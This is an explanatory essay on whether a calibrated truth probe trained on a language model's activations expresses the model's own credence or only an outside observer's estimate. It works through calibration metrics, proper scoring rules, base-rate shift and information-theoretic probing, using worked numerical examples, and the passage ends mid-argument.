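# Does a calibrated truth probe report a language model's confidence or an observer's estimate?

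## What are a truth probe, a calibrated score and a credence?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. The probe is separate from the model and takes these numbers as input, not the sentence itself. It outputs a score between 0 and 1. Researchers build truth probes because models often output falsehoods, and because a model's output may be a poor guide to the information inside it.

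Suppose a truth probe gives the statement "Agadir is in Morocco" a score of 0.8, and its scores are well calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. The calibration check compared scores with facts about cities and didn't measure how sure the model was, so it doesn't show that the model is 80% sure that Agadir is in Morocco. Whether the 0.8 is the model's own confidence or only an outsider's estimate depends on how a probe works, what calibration guarantees and what it takes to be 80% sure of something.

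### From a sentence to a score

A model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

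*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) ran its experiments on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. For each prompt, it recorded the final token's vector from the input stage and from every layer, a total of 35 vectors, or 89,600 numbers.

A truth probe usually takes one such vector. The end of the statement is the natural place to take it from, because only the activations there can contain information from the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and, for Meta's Llama 2 13B, took the layer-15 activations at the closing punctuation mark.

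The commonest kind of probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The score p is 0.5 when w·h + b is zero, and it approaches 1 for large positive sums and 0 for large negative ones. If the Agadir sentence gives a sum of 1.39, then exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and the score is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

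To train the probe, someone collects a few hundred or a few thousand statements, labels each as true or false, runs them through the language model and stores the activations. A standard procedure then searches for the w and b with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. A score of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the statement is true and 1.61 if it is false. This training doesn't change the language model. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a set of statements and used the other 20% when they tested on the same set.

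People take the labels for training a probe from maps and dictionaries, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone can check that this is false, but the model might not label it false, since its training text may never have mentioned Bissau. The probe is trained to match the map either way.

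For simple statements, such probes mostly pick up more than patterns of wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's published probes with a classifier that used only the words of each statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, the classifier sorted true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary with an accuracy of 0.49, about chance, while the probes reached 0.97. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, and their probes fell from perfect separation of true from false to roughly chance. So a trained model's activations carry information about truth that the wording alone doesn't. But the probes don't always generalize to closely related statements. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, accuracy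 was 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

The logistic formula keeps every score between 0 and 1, but as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, that does not make the score a calibrated probability. Scores are calibrated if about 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other score.

The table gives invented results for two probes on 1,000 statements, half of them true. Both probes hand out the same scores equally often.

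| Score | Number of statements | Share true, probe A | Share true, probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 150 | 20% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 80% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 95% | 80% |

Probe A is perfectly calibrated on these statements. Probe B is overconfident, because its scores are more extreme than the actual frequencies. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the statements into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of true statements, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Probe A has an ECE of 0 and probe B has one of about 0.13. Platt scaling can often correct an overconfident probe without retraining it, by fitting a second logistic curve that maps the probe's raw scores onto better ones. Bao and colleagues used this method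 on a type of probe that doesn't output probabilities.

Any such measurement is somewhat rough because the sample is finite. A score of 0.5 for a fair coin is exactly right, but about three times in four, ten tosses give more or fewer than five heads, and the score then looks slightly off. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, 2025) points out that on finite samples, all earlier calibration measures could favour a predictor that departs from the true probabilities, and it constructs a measure that does not.

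A probe can be well calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. For example, a third probe that gives every statement a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero on a collection in which half the statements are true. A fourth probe that gives 0.6 to every true statement and 0.4 to every false one has an accuracy of 100%, but it is poorly calibrated because all the statements it scores at 0.6 are true, rather than 60% of them. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and it is 0.5 for the constant probe and 1 for the perfect sorter. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), reflects both calibration and separation.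 Lower is better, and it is 0.25 for the constant probe, 0.16 for the perfect sorter and 0.10 for probe A.

In practice, too, two scores can be equally good at discrimination but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events. Its probe is similar to a truth probe but estimates whether the model's forecast will turn out correct. The study compared the probe's scores with the probabilities the model wrote in its answers. The two were about equally good at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the written probabilities. Forecasts to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

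The same probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on a separate set of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's coverage, although the probe itself had not changed. Calibration depends on the population of statements as well as the probe, so a probe that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another.

### Degrees of belief

A credence, or "confidence" in everyday language, is a subject's own degree of belief in a proposition. For example, a person who is 80% confident that something holds has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A state counts as a credence mostly because of what it does.

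A credence guides choices. Other things being equal, a traveller with a credence of 0.8 that Agadir is in Morocco should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. The encyclopedia treats this link to betting as a simplification, since someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket however sure she is. Still, it would be odd to call a state confidence if it had no effect on anything she did. A credence also responds to evidence, so the traveller's 0.8 should go up if she finds Agadir on a map of Morocco.

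A credence can be mistaken. If the traveller had been 80% sure that Agadir was in Algeria, that would have been her credence even though Agadir is not in Algeria. Her credences could also be badly calibrated, with only half of the things she is 80% sure of turning out true, and they would still be her credences. A person's confidence is a different quantity from how often she is right, and it takes some luck or skill for the two to match.

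Philosophers dispute which of these features are essential to credence and which just tend to accompany it. For language models, Herrmann and Levinstein focus on belief as something that tracks the truth and guides action, mainly the production of text. They also explain why researchers would use a probe to look for it. An experimenter can measure a person's credences by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. Researchers can, however, inspect all of its activations.

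### Two readings of 0.8

The score of 0.8 for "Agadir is in Morocco" therefore has two readings. It could mean that the model is 80% sure that Agadir is in Morocco, or that 80% of statements whose activations the probe scores at 0.8 are true.

If the model is 80% sure about Agadir, the number describes a state of the model. We would expect that state to affect its behavior, such as whether it hedges when a user asks about Agadir or how it reacts to a prompt that places the city in Algeria. The statement about frequency implies no such effects. It gives a conditional probability, the chance that a statement is true given its score, which we can estimate from a list of scores and an atlas. It would still be correct if the model were certain about Agadir or had no degrees of belief at all.

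Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan used to infer whether a person believes a claim. In such a case, the observer's estimate can differ from the person's confidence. A technician might find that scans like a given person's accompany true claims 80% of the time, while that person has no doubt about the claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad discuss a closely related problem, which is how to interpret a score of 0.5. The model may be uncertain, or the probe may be bad at telling true from false in that region of the activations. Calibration is necessary to distinguish the two cases, as they argue, but it is not sufficient. A probe that scores every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the statements are true, and it gives that score whether the model is uncertain or certain.

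Several papers describe probes in line with the first reading, as measuring what the model itself believes. Marks and Tegmark aim to find techniques that determine whether a model believes a statement, and Bao and colleagues describe the ideal probe similarly. Others write about degrees of belief. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) describe the output of a logistic formula like the one above as "intended to estimate the model's credence" in a claim. Sarfati and colleagues write that they train probes to read the forecasting model's "confidence directly from its internal state", though they train them on whether the forecast came true. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes activations as containing signals about the model's "internal confidence" that a light probe can extract. Savcisens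 and Eliassi-Rad have doubts about labels, but they also want calibrated outputs that can be interpreted as the model's degree of support for a statement.

Some of this is shorthand, and some authors qualify it. Bao and colleagues say that their probes probably capture an overlap between objective truth and what people widely accept, and that they did not test whether the model uses the distinction their probes draw. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) make the strongest claim and also qualify it the most. They define a quantity as the probability that a model assigns to a statement, estimate it with a calibrated probe, and build an account of the model's beliefs on the result. Their discussion then describes the same numbers as estimates of support based on the model's activations, not as "direct observations of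 a uniquely defined latent credence distribution".

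## Whose probability does a calibrated probe score express?

A calibrated probe score is an observer's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, given only the model's activations on that statement and a labelled sample of other statements. No step in training or checking a probe measures how sure the model is.

### What the training penalty favours

Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 training statements all produce exactly the same activations and that 80 of them are true. The activations are the probe's only input, so all 100 statements must get the same score. The average log penalty is 0.53 for a score of 0.7, 0.50 for a score of 0.8, and 0.54 for a score of 0.9. The penalty is lowest when the score equals the share of true statements.

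This holds for any share. If q is the share of true statements and p is the score, then

average log penalty = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is at p = q. The average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is also lowest at p = q because only the first term depends on the score. Both penalties are therefore strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the actual probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call that probability the true posterior. For a truth probe, it is P(true | activations), the probability that a statement from the training population is true given its activations.

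Strictly proper scoring rules can also elicit a person's credences, which may be one reason why people read probe scores as credences. If a weather forecaster is scored with a log penalty, her expected penalty is lowest when she announces the probability she actually believes. This works because she chooses the forecast and wants a lower penalty. When someone trains a probe, an optimization procedure chooses the weights to lower the penalty against labels from an atlas. The language model makes no choice in this process and receives no penalty. The scoring rule still works as usual, but the probability it elicits is the one that best fits the labels.

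*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits logistic regression probes to the final token's activations, using 70% of each dataset for training and minimizing the log penalty over 1,000 steps. It first subtracts the average activation vector and omits the constant b so that the direction passes through the origin. As a result, a statement with exactly average activations always gets a score of 0.5, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

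The derivation applies to probes trained on truth labels, so it doesn't cover methods like the one Hess and Levine discuss, which uses the relation between a claim and its negation.

### Calibration is a weaker property

A probe that reached the minimum everywhere would output P(true | activations) for every statement. Calibration requires only that P(true | score) = score. A calibrated score therefore equals the average of P(true | activations) over all statements with that score, and the probabilities for individual statements can lie far from that average.

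Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate this with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer. As calibration requires, 60% of the group have cancer, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found that researchers often confuse calibrated scores with true posteriors, partly because they use "posterior probability" for both and partly because some plain-English definitions of calibration are wrong. Even a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can have a score that differs from the true posterior for every input, and the paper constructs an example.

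The extreme case is a probe that always outputs the same number, like the 0.5 probe in the previous section. It is calibrated whenever that number equals the base rate, the share of true statements in the collection. We can compute the base rate without running the model, so it isn't the model's confidence.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure what such a forecast loses. In their example there are two equally common kinds of input, and the outcome is positive in 90% of cases of one kind and 10% of cases of the other. A constant score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, which they split into three parts:

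| Part of the Brier score | What it measures | Constant score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Gap between the score and the frequency at that score | 0 |
| Grouping loss | Spread of the true posteriors among inputs with the same score | 0.16 |
| Irreducible loss | Uncertainty that remains when the input is known | 0.09 |

A calibration check covers only the first row. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces this observation to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general divide into a calibration part and a part for failing to separate the classes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

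Suppose a truth probe gives 200 statements a score of 0.8. Half of them are about cities, and 95 of these are true. The other half are about medicines, and 65 of these are true. Altogether 160 of the 200 are true, so the score is calibrated. The statement "Agadir is in Morocco" has a probability of 0.8 for someone who knows only its score, and 0.95 for someone who also knows that it is about a city. These probabilities don't conflict, because they are based on different information. For this reason, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado say that calibration is always relative to an information level. But if the model has a credence about Agadir, that credence doesn't go up when an observer learns what the statement is about.

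### The same activations at different base rates

Suppose a pattern of activations occurs with 40% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and a probe gives every statement with this pattern the same score. If half of 1,000 statements are true, the pattern occurs with 200 true statements and 50 false ones, so the calibrated score is 200/250, or 0.8. If only a fifth are true, the pattern occurs with 80 true statements and 80 false ones, so the calibrated score is 0.5.

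| Share of statements that are true | True statements with the pattern | False statements with the pattern | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 200 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 20 | 95 | 0.17 |

The model's state is the same in every row, because its activations for "Agadir is in Morocco" depend on its weights and the text it processes, not on which other statements are in the researcher's dataset. So if the model has a credence about Agadir, it is the same in all four rows. All four scores are perfectly calibrated, but at most one of them can equal that credence.

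These numbers follow from Bayes' theorem. Seeing the pattern multiplies the odds (the probability of true divided by the probability of false) by 0.4/0.1, or 4. At a base rate of one half, the prior odds are 1, so the new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. At a base rate of one fifth, the prior odds are 1/4, so the new odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. In a logistic probe, the sum w·h + b is the logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 for a score of 0.8 and 0 for a score of 0.5. We can therefore adapt the probe to the new collection by subtracting 1.39 from b, without changing the weights w or looking at the activations again.

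Machine-learning researchers call this situation prior probability shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the shares of the classes that leaves the distribution of features within each class unchanged, and corrects the scores with Bayes' theorem. Even an ideal classifier needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) used artificial data with a formula for the exact posteriors. These posteriors were calibrated on the original population but not after the class shares changed.

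*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used probes to estimate whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question about it. The study set up the probes on a pool of cases in which the model had seen enough half the time. In seven of the twelve test settings, the model had seen enough in only 13% to 29% of cases. In those settings, the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one, and adjusting it with eight labelled videos closed 93% of the gap. In the five balanced settings, the gap was under one point before the adjustment, which made accuracy worse. The study attributes the gain entirely to the base rate. The video models were frozen throughout, so the adjustment changed only how people interpreted their activations.

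Calibration gives us no reason to prefer one population over another, because the score is calibrated in every row of the table. A score calibrated on one particular population might still be the model's confidence, perhaps a population of statements in the proportions in which they appeared in the model's training data, but we would need some other reason to choose that population.

The factor of 4 is a better candidate for a fact about the model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates a classifier's probability into a part that comes from the base rate and a part that stays the same when only the base rate changes. But the factor measures evidence, and we still have to combine it with a prior to get a probability. It also depends on the choice of statements. If a researcher replaces absurd falsehoods like "Agadir is in Peru" with near misses like "Agadir is in Algeria",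 the pattern might occur with 30% of the false statements instead of 10%. The calibrated score at a base rate of one half would then drop from 0.8 to 0.57.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and a document it receives, encountered this limit. It proves that adding a constant to the log-odds gives the exact new probability if only the base rate has changed. On one dataset, calibration error was lowest when the study used the true share of correct documents as the base rate, as the proof predicts. On another, ClashEval, the true share was again best, but the error stayed high because more than the base rate had changed.

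### Labels, probe design and recalibration

Besides the activations and the population, a probe score depends on the labels, the kind of probe, the amount of training data and any later recalibration, all of which people choose.

A probe's calibration depends on the labels used. "Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan" is true if we label statements with an atlas from 1995 and false if we use a current one. A probe can be calibrated against either atlas, with the same activations as input. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use one symbol for the distribution of truth labels in a dataset and another for the distribution in a model, but the training penalty contains only the dataset's labels.

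The score also depends on which labels are available. Dies and colleagues label statements "true", "false" or "neither", using "neither" for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Suppose that, for some pattern of activations, 40% of the statements are true, 10% are false and 50% are neither. A calibrated three-way probe gives "true" a score of 0.4. If we remove the statements about invented things, a calibrated two-way probe gives the same pattern a score of 0.8. It would be strange if removing those statements from the dataset also doubled the model's confidence in a statement about a real city such as Agadir.

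Researchers also choose the probe's design. Sarfati and colleagues, whose probes estimate whether a model's forecast will turn out correct, tried summarizing activations across a text's tokens with a plain average, a weighted average with learned weights, and a measure of how the activations vary together. Probes with learned weights separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, while those based on joint variation separated them equally well and were far better calibrated. All of these probes used the same model, so they can't all have reported its confidence accurately. The researchers deployed the better-calibrated kind, which is sensible if the aim is to predict correctness. But it may not be the more faithful report of what the model believes, since the model might be overconfident too. Researchers often choose the layer in a similar way. Dies and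 colleagues, for example, picked the one whose calibrated scores had the lowest log penalty against the labels.

Recalibration changes a probe's scores after training. Dies and colleagues note that their probes' raw scores "cannot be directly interpreted as probabilities". They train each probe on about 55% of the statements, use another 20% to fit a logistic regression that converts raw scores into probabilities, and keep the rest for testing. The regression is fitted to the statements' truth labels, so the researchers turn raw scores into probabilities by estimating how often statements with a given score are true.

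Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the best possible recalibration replaces each score with P(true | score). This removes the miscalibration but leaves the grouping loss unchanged. If the conversion never reverses the order of two scores, it also preserves the ranking of statements, apart from ties. An overconfident probe that gives 0.95 to statements of which 80% are true will give them 0.8 after ideal recalibration, although the model's own confidence has not changed.

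Training on whether forecasts came true pushes any sufficiently flexible probe towards calibrated scores, whether or not the model contains a calibrated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues conclude from their results that a light probe "recovers the well-calibrated confidence that the model's own verbalization distorts", which suggests that the probe copies a confidence already in the model. In their experiment with GLM-4.7-Flash, which had no special training in their forecasting setting, the probe learned from 11,835 answers labelled as correct or incorrect, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.054, against 0.287 for the probabilities the model wrote. The result shows that the activations are informative about correctness. It is weak evidence that the model had a better-calibrated opinion than the one it wrote down, because the labelled answers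 gave the probe a record of the model's past mistakes, and the calibration could have come from that record.

### Information in the activations and knowledge in the probe

Some of the knowledge behind a good score may be in the probe and not in the model. The argument for this uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem is that no calculation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else, where mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

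*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to probes. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences have the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, so they contain just as much information about the label as the sentence does. The paper is about grammatical labels such as parts of speech, but the proof works for any label, including "true" and "false".

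The assumption that no two sentences share their activations holds for standard language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token in these models. Exceptions require deliberate engineering, such as giving two vocabulary items identical vectors. They found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from one layer's activations at all positions.

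These results imply that P(true | activations), taken literally, is 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, even for statements about places the model has never come across. Agadir either is in Morocco or isn't, so anyone who has all the facts can label the sentence "Agadir is in Morocco" correctly. Since the activations identify the sentence, they determine its label too. The 100 statements with identical activations in the derivation above don't exist in practice. Real probes give scores like 0.8 because they are too simple, or were trained on too little data, to tell some true statements from some false ones.

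A very powerful probe could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the activations and then look it up in an encyclopedia. It would give "The city of Bissau is in Congo" a score near 0 even if the model's training text had never mentioned Bissau. Its scores would be calibrated and almost always right, but all of the geographical knowledge would be in the probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". The same could be said of a perfect truth probe, with "the world" in place of "language".

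Actual truth probes are much simpler. *Conditional probing* (2021) replies to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information isn't the point of probing. Activations are more useful than the raw sentence because the model has already done some of the computation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may make information easier to extract, although they say this is hard to define.

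An experiment from the previous section supports the reply. Bao and colleagues' probes separated true from false statements perfectly on a trained Llama model, but did about as well as chance when the model's weights were replaced with random ones. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers networks with random weights, so the random network's activations should contain as much information about truth, in the information-theoretic sense, as the trained network's. The probes worked on the trained network because training had arranged its activations so that a weighted sum could separate true from false. A logistic regression is too small to store the facts needed to do this itself, so the model does most of the sorting. But the model only puts true and false statements in different places, and the number that the probe assigns to each place still comes from the labels.

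### The probe as a Bayesian agent

Pimentel and colleagues' measurements didn't satisfy a constraint that, in theory, the true quantities must satisfy. They compared BERT, an earlier Google model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone, yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

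Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, made this limitation part of the theory. They treat a probe as a Bayesian agent, here a formal device made up of a family of possible rules for predicting labels from activations, a prior (a probability for each rule before any data) and a labelled sample. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the sample into new probabilities for the rules. The agent's belief about a new case is the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by these new probabilities.

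In this framework, a probability expresses an agent's belief, and the agent is the probe. The definition does not require the model that produced the activations to have beliefs of its own.

A simple counting rule shows how such a belief depends on data. Pimentel and Cotterell use it for the frequencies of labels, and with the two labels "true" and "false" the probability of "true" is

(number of true statements seen + 1) / (number of statements seen + 2)

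If we apply the rule to statements with the same pattern of activations, the probability that the next one is true starts at 0.5. It rises to 4/5, or 0.8, after three such statements, all true, and to 12/13, or about 0.92, after another eight true ones. The model's reaction to the next such statement is the same at each stage, and only the sample size has changed.

For the part of the agent that uses activations, Pimentel and Cotterell use ordinary training to find the single most probable rule, because averaging over all rules would be too hard to compute. They rely on a known equivalence between weight decay, a common training setting that penalizes large weights, and a prior that favours weights near zero. Small weights keep scores close to 0.5, so a researcher who turns up the weight decay to prevent overfitting is in effect giving the agent a more cautious prior, even if she has never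 thought of her probe as having one.

A prior can also produce a confident score without evidence. In a two-label version of an example from the paper, half the statements are true, and some feature of the activations is unrelated to truth. The agent's prior nevertheless favours a match between the feature and the label, so before seeing any data, the agent gives "true" a probability of 2/3 when the feature is present and 1/3 when it is absent. Its average log penalty is 0.75, compared with 0.69 for an agent that ignores the feature, so using the feature makes its predictions worse.

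Pimentel and Cotterell define the information in activations as how much using them lowers the agent's average log penalty, and this example shows that the amount can be negative. The data-processing inequality also fails for information in this sense, so a language model can make a sentence more informative for an agent that has little data. Both effects appeared in their experiments on grammar. With very small samples, activations from BERT and similar models led to worse predictions of grammatical relations in English than label frequencies alone. With the full English dataset, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was the most informative source.

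More data fits the agent's belief to the actual relation between activations and labels, not to the model's belief. If the right rule is in the family and has some prior probability, then under standard conditions the measured information converges to the true mutual information as the sample grows. If the right rule isn't in the family, it converges to the best the family can achieve. With a flexible enough form and an unlimited sample, a truth probe would give "Agadir is in Morocco" a probability approaching 1, no matter how low the model's confidence in it was.

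### What the observer is supposed to know

The observer is anyone who knows the labelled sample, has the new statement's activations only in the form the probe can use, and has no other evidence. A calibrated score is how confident she should be that the statement is true. If she could decode the sentence and recognize it as a claim about Morocco, she could also use what she knows about Morocco.

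A probe score is not the credence of the researcher who trained the probe, because she usually knows something that the score leaves out. For example, if she has checked an atlas, her own probability that Agadir is in Morocco is close to 1, even if her probe outputs 0.8. She can accept both numbers without contradicting herself. If the statement is in her training set, her data also includes its label.

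Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's framework accommodates all of these positions. They order levels of information from the score alone, to the full input (here, the activations), to the state of the world. Each level has its own probability that the statement is true, given the information at that level. For Agadir, this probability might be 0.8 given the score, and it is 1 given the state of the world. None of these probabilities is the model's credence, because credence is a state of the model and they don't describe how sure the model is.

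A user who has never heard of Agadir and has no atlas comes closest to the observer's position. She can reasonably take the 0.8 as her own credence if her statement comes from a population like the one on which the probe was calibrated. If she knows that only a fifth of the statements she deals with are true, but half of the statements used for calibration were, she should correct the score before using it.

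## How far can a calibrated score and the model's own confidence come apart?

A probe score and the model's credence can still be the same number. Suppose the model has a credence in every statement it processes, and its activations h determine that credence, so that we can write it as c(h). An ideal probe outputs P(true | h), the probability that a statement is true given its activations. The two numbers agree on every statement only if

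c(h) = P(true | h) for every h

The ideal probe's score equals the model's credence only if that credence is already the best estimate that the model's whole state allows. If the state contains information about truth that the credence leaves out, the probe uses it and the two numbers differ.

### When the two numbers agree

A calibrated model can fail this condition. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 statements, and 70 of them are true. Fifty are about rivers, of which 45 are true, and the other 50 are about vitamins, of which 25 are true. The model's activations distinguish the two topics, but its credence doesn't reflect the difference. An ideal probe gives 0.9 to the statements about rivers and 0.5 to those about vitamins. The model and the probe are both perfectly calibrated, but they disagree about all 100 statements.

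The probe's scores in this example still average 0.7, because a calibrated credence, like a calibrated score, equals the average ideal score of the cases that receive it. This constraint doesn't hold for a badly calibrated model, so the gap between the probe's score and the model's confidence can come close to 1.

We can calculate the size of the gap. Write c for the credence and P for the ideal score. By the formula for squared error in the previous section, the credence has an expected squared error of (c − P)² + P(1 − P) on a statement, and the ideal probe has one of P(1 − P). Averaging over all statements gives

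average of (c − P)² = Brier score of the credences − Brier score of the ideal probe

In the example, this is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, the square of the gap of 0.2. So the further the ideal score is from the credence, the more it improves on the credence as a predictor of the truth. This is a problem for anyone who wants a probe both to report the model's confidence and to improve on it. But researchers usually can't apply the formula, because they would first need to know the model's credences.

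Taken literally, the condition is almost impossible to meet. As the previous section explained, the activations identify the sentence, so P(true | h) is always 0 or 1, and only an infallible model would have matching credences. A more realistic version replaces h with whatever the probe can extract from it. The model can then have more information than the probe. For example, the model might be certain that Agadir is in Morocco, while a simple probe can only place the sentence in a region of activation space where 80% of statements are true.

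Even perfect agreement between the score and the model's credence would not show that they are the same quantity. Thermometers in Agadir and Casablanca might show the same temperature all week, but each measures the air in its own city, and their readings would differ when the weather did. Similarly, recalibrating a probe for a population with a lower base rate lowers the score without changing the model's state.

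### A model that is sure of myths

Suppose a model has picked up common myths from its training text, such as the claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. It acts as if it were 95% sure of them. It states them without hedging, relies on them in longer answers and repeats them when a user objects. A researcher collects 1,000 statements that put the model in this kind of state and finds that 100 of them are true. Some claims that sound like folklore are correct, such as the claim that an octopus has three hearts.

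A calibrated probe that recognizes these states must give them a score of 0.10. The average log penalty on the 1,000 statements is 0.33 for a score of 0.10 and 2.70 for a score of 0.95, so training pushes the probe away from the model's apparent confidence of 0.95. The 0.10 is the better number for judging whether goldfish forget everything, while the 0.95 is better for predicting whether the model will repeat the myth.

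Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a similar example. A stock price forecaster has an uncle whose advice is always wrong, so she predicts the opposite of whatever he tells her. Her forecasts are good and depend entirely on his opinions, but they aren't his opinions, and he buys stocks based on his own predictions.

The gap in the myth example also depends on the activations distinguishing myths from ordinary facts in a way the probe can use. Suppose they don't, and the probe must give the same score to the 1,000 folklore statements and to 9,000 ordinary ones, of which 8,900 are true. Across both groups, 9,000 of the 10,000 statements are true, so the calibrated score is 0.90. This is much closer to the model's apparent confidence, but only because the probe can't tell the myths from the ordinary facts.

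There is some evidence that activations carry the information a probe would need to give lower scores to popular errors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to detect falsehoods that people believed in a particular era. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe, so a single probe could use both directions to score statements. The study also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

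### A system that only stores the sentence

The model in the myth example has something like a confidence, but a score can be calibrated even when there is none. For example, a program could replace each letter of a sentence with a number and store the list. A powerful enough probe, like the one with an encyclopedia in the previous section, could supply all the geographical knowledge itself and give "Agadir is in Morocco" a well-calibrated score of 0.8. The program has no more opinion about Agadir than a notebook containing the sentence, so there is no c(h) for the score to match.

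The simple probes researchers normally use could do a more limited version of this. They could detect a sentence's topic or length from the activations and learn from the labels how often sentences of that kind are true.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe whose score can't be the writing model's confidence, because the method never uses that model's activations. One language model writes a text, a second processes it, and a probe on the second model's activations estimates whether the text contains unsupported claims. The probe reached 0.894 on pooled test data and averaged 0.859 when each type of task was scored separately. Part of the pooled figure came from differences in base rates between the tasks and between the models that wrote the texts. The second model may well do some of the evaluation, so this isn't a pure case of storage, but it shows that a probe can score a text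 well without access to the state of whatever produced it.

### Labels taken from the model's answers

Both examples label statements by whether they are actually true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that a probe trained on such labels may capture the researchers' labelling choices rather than what the model represents. To avoid this, one could ask the model about each statement and use its answers as the labels. In the myth example, the probe would then give the myths high scores, which would seem to match the model's confidence better.

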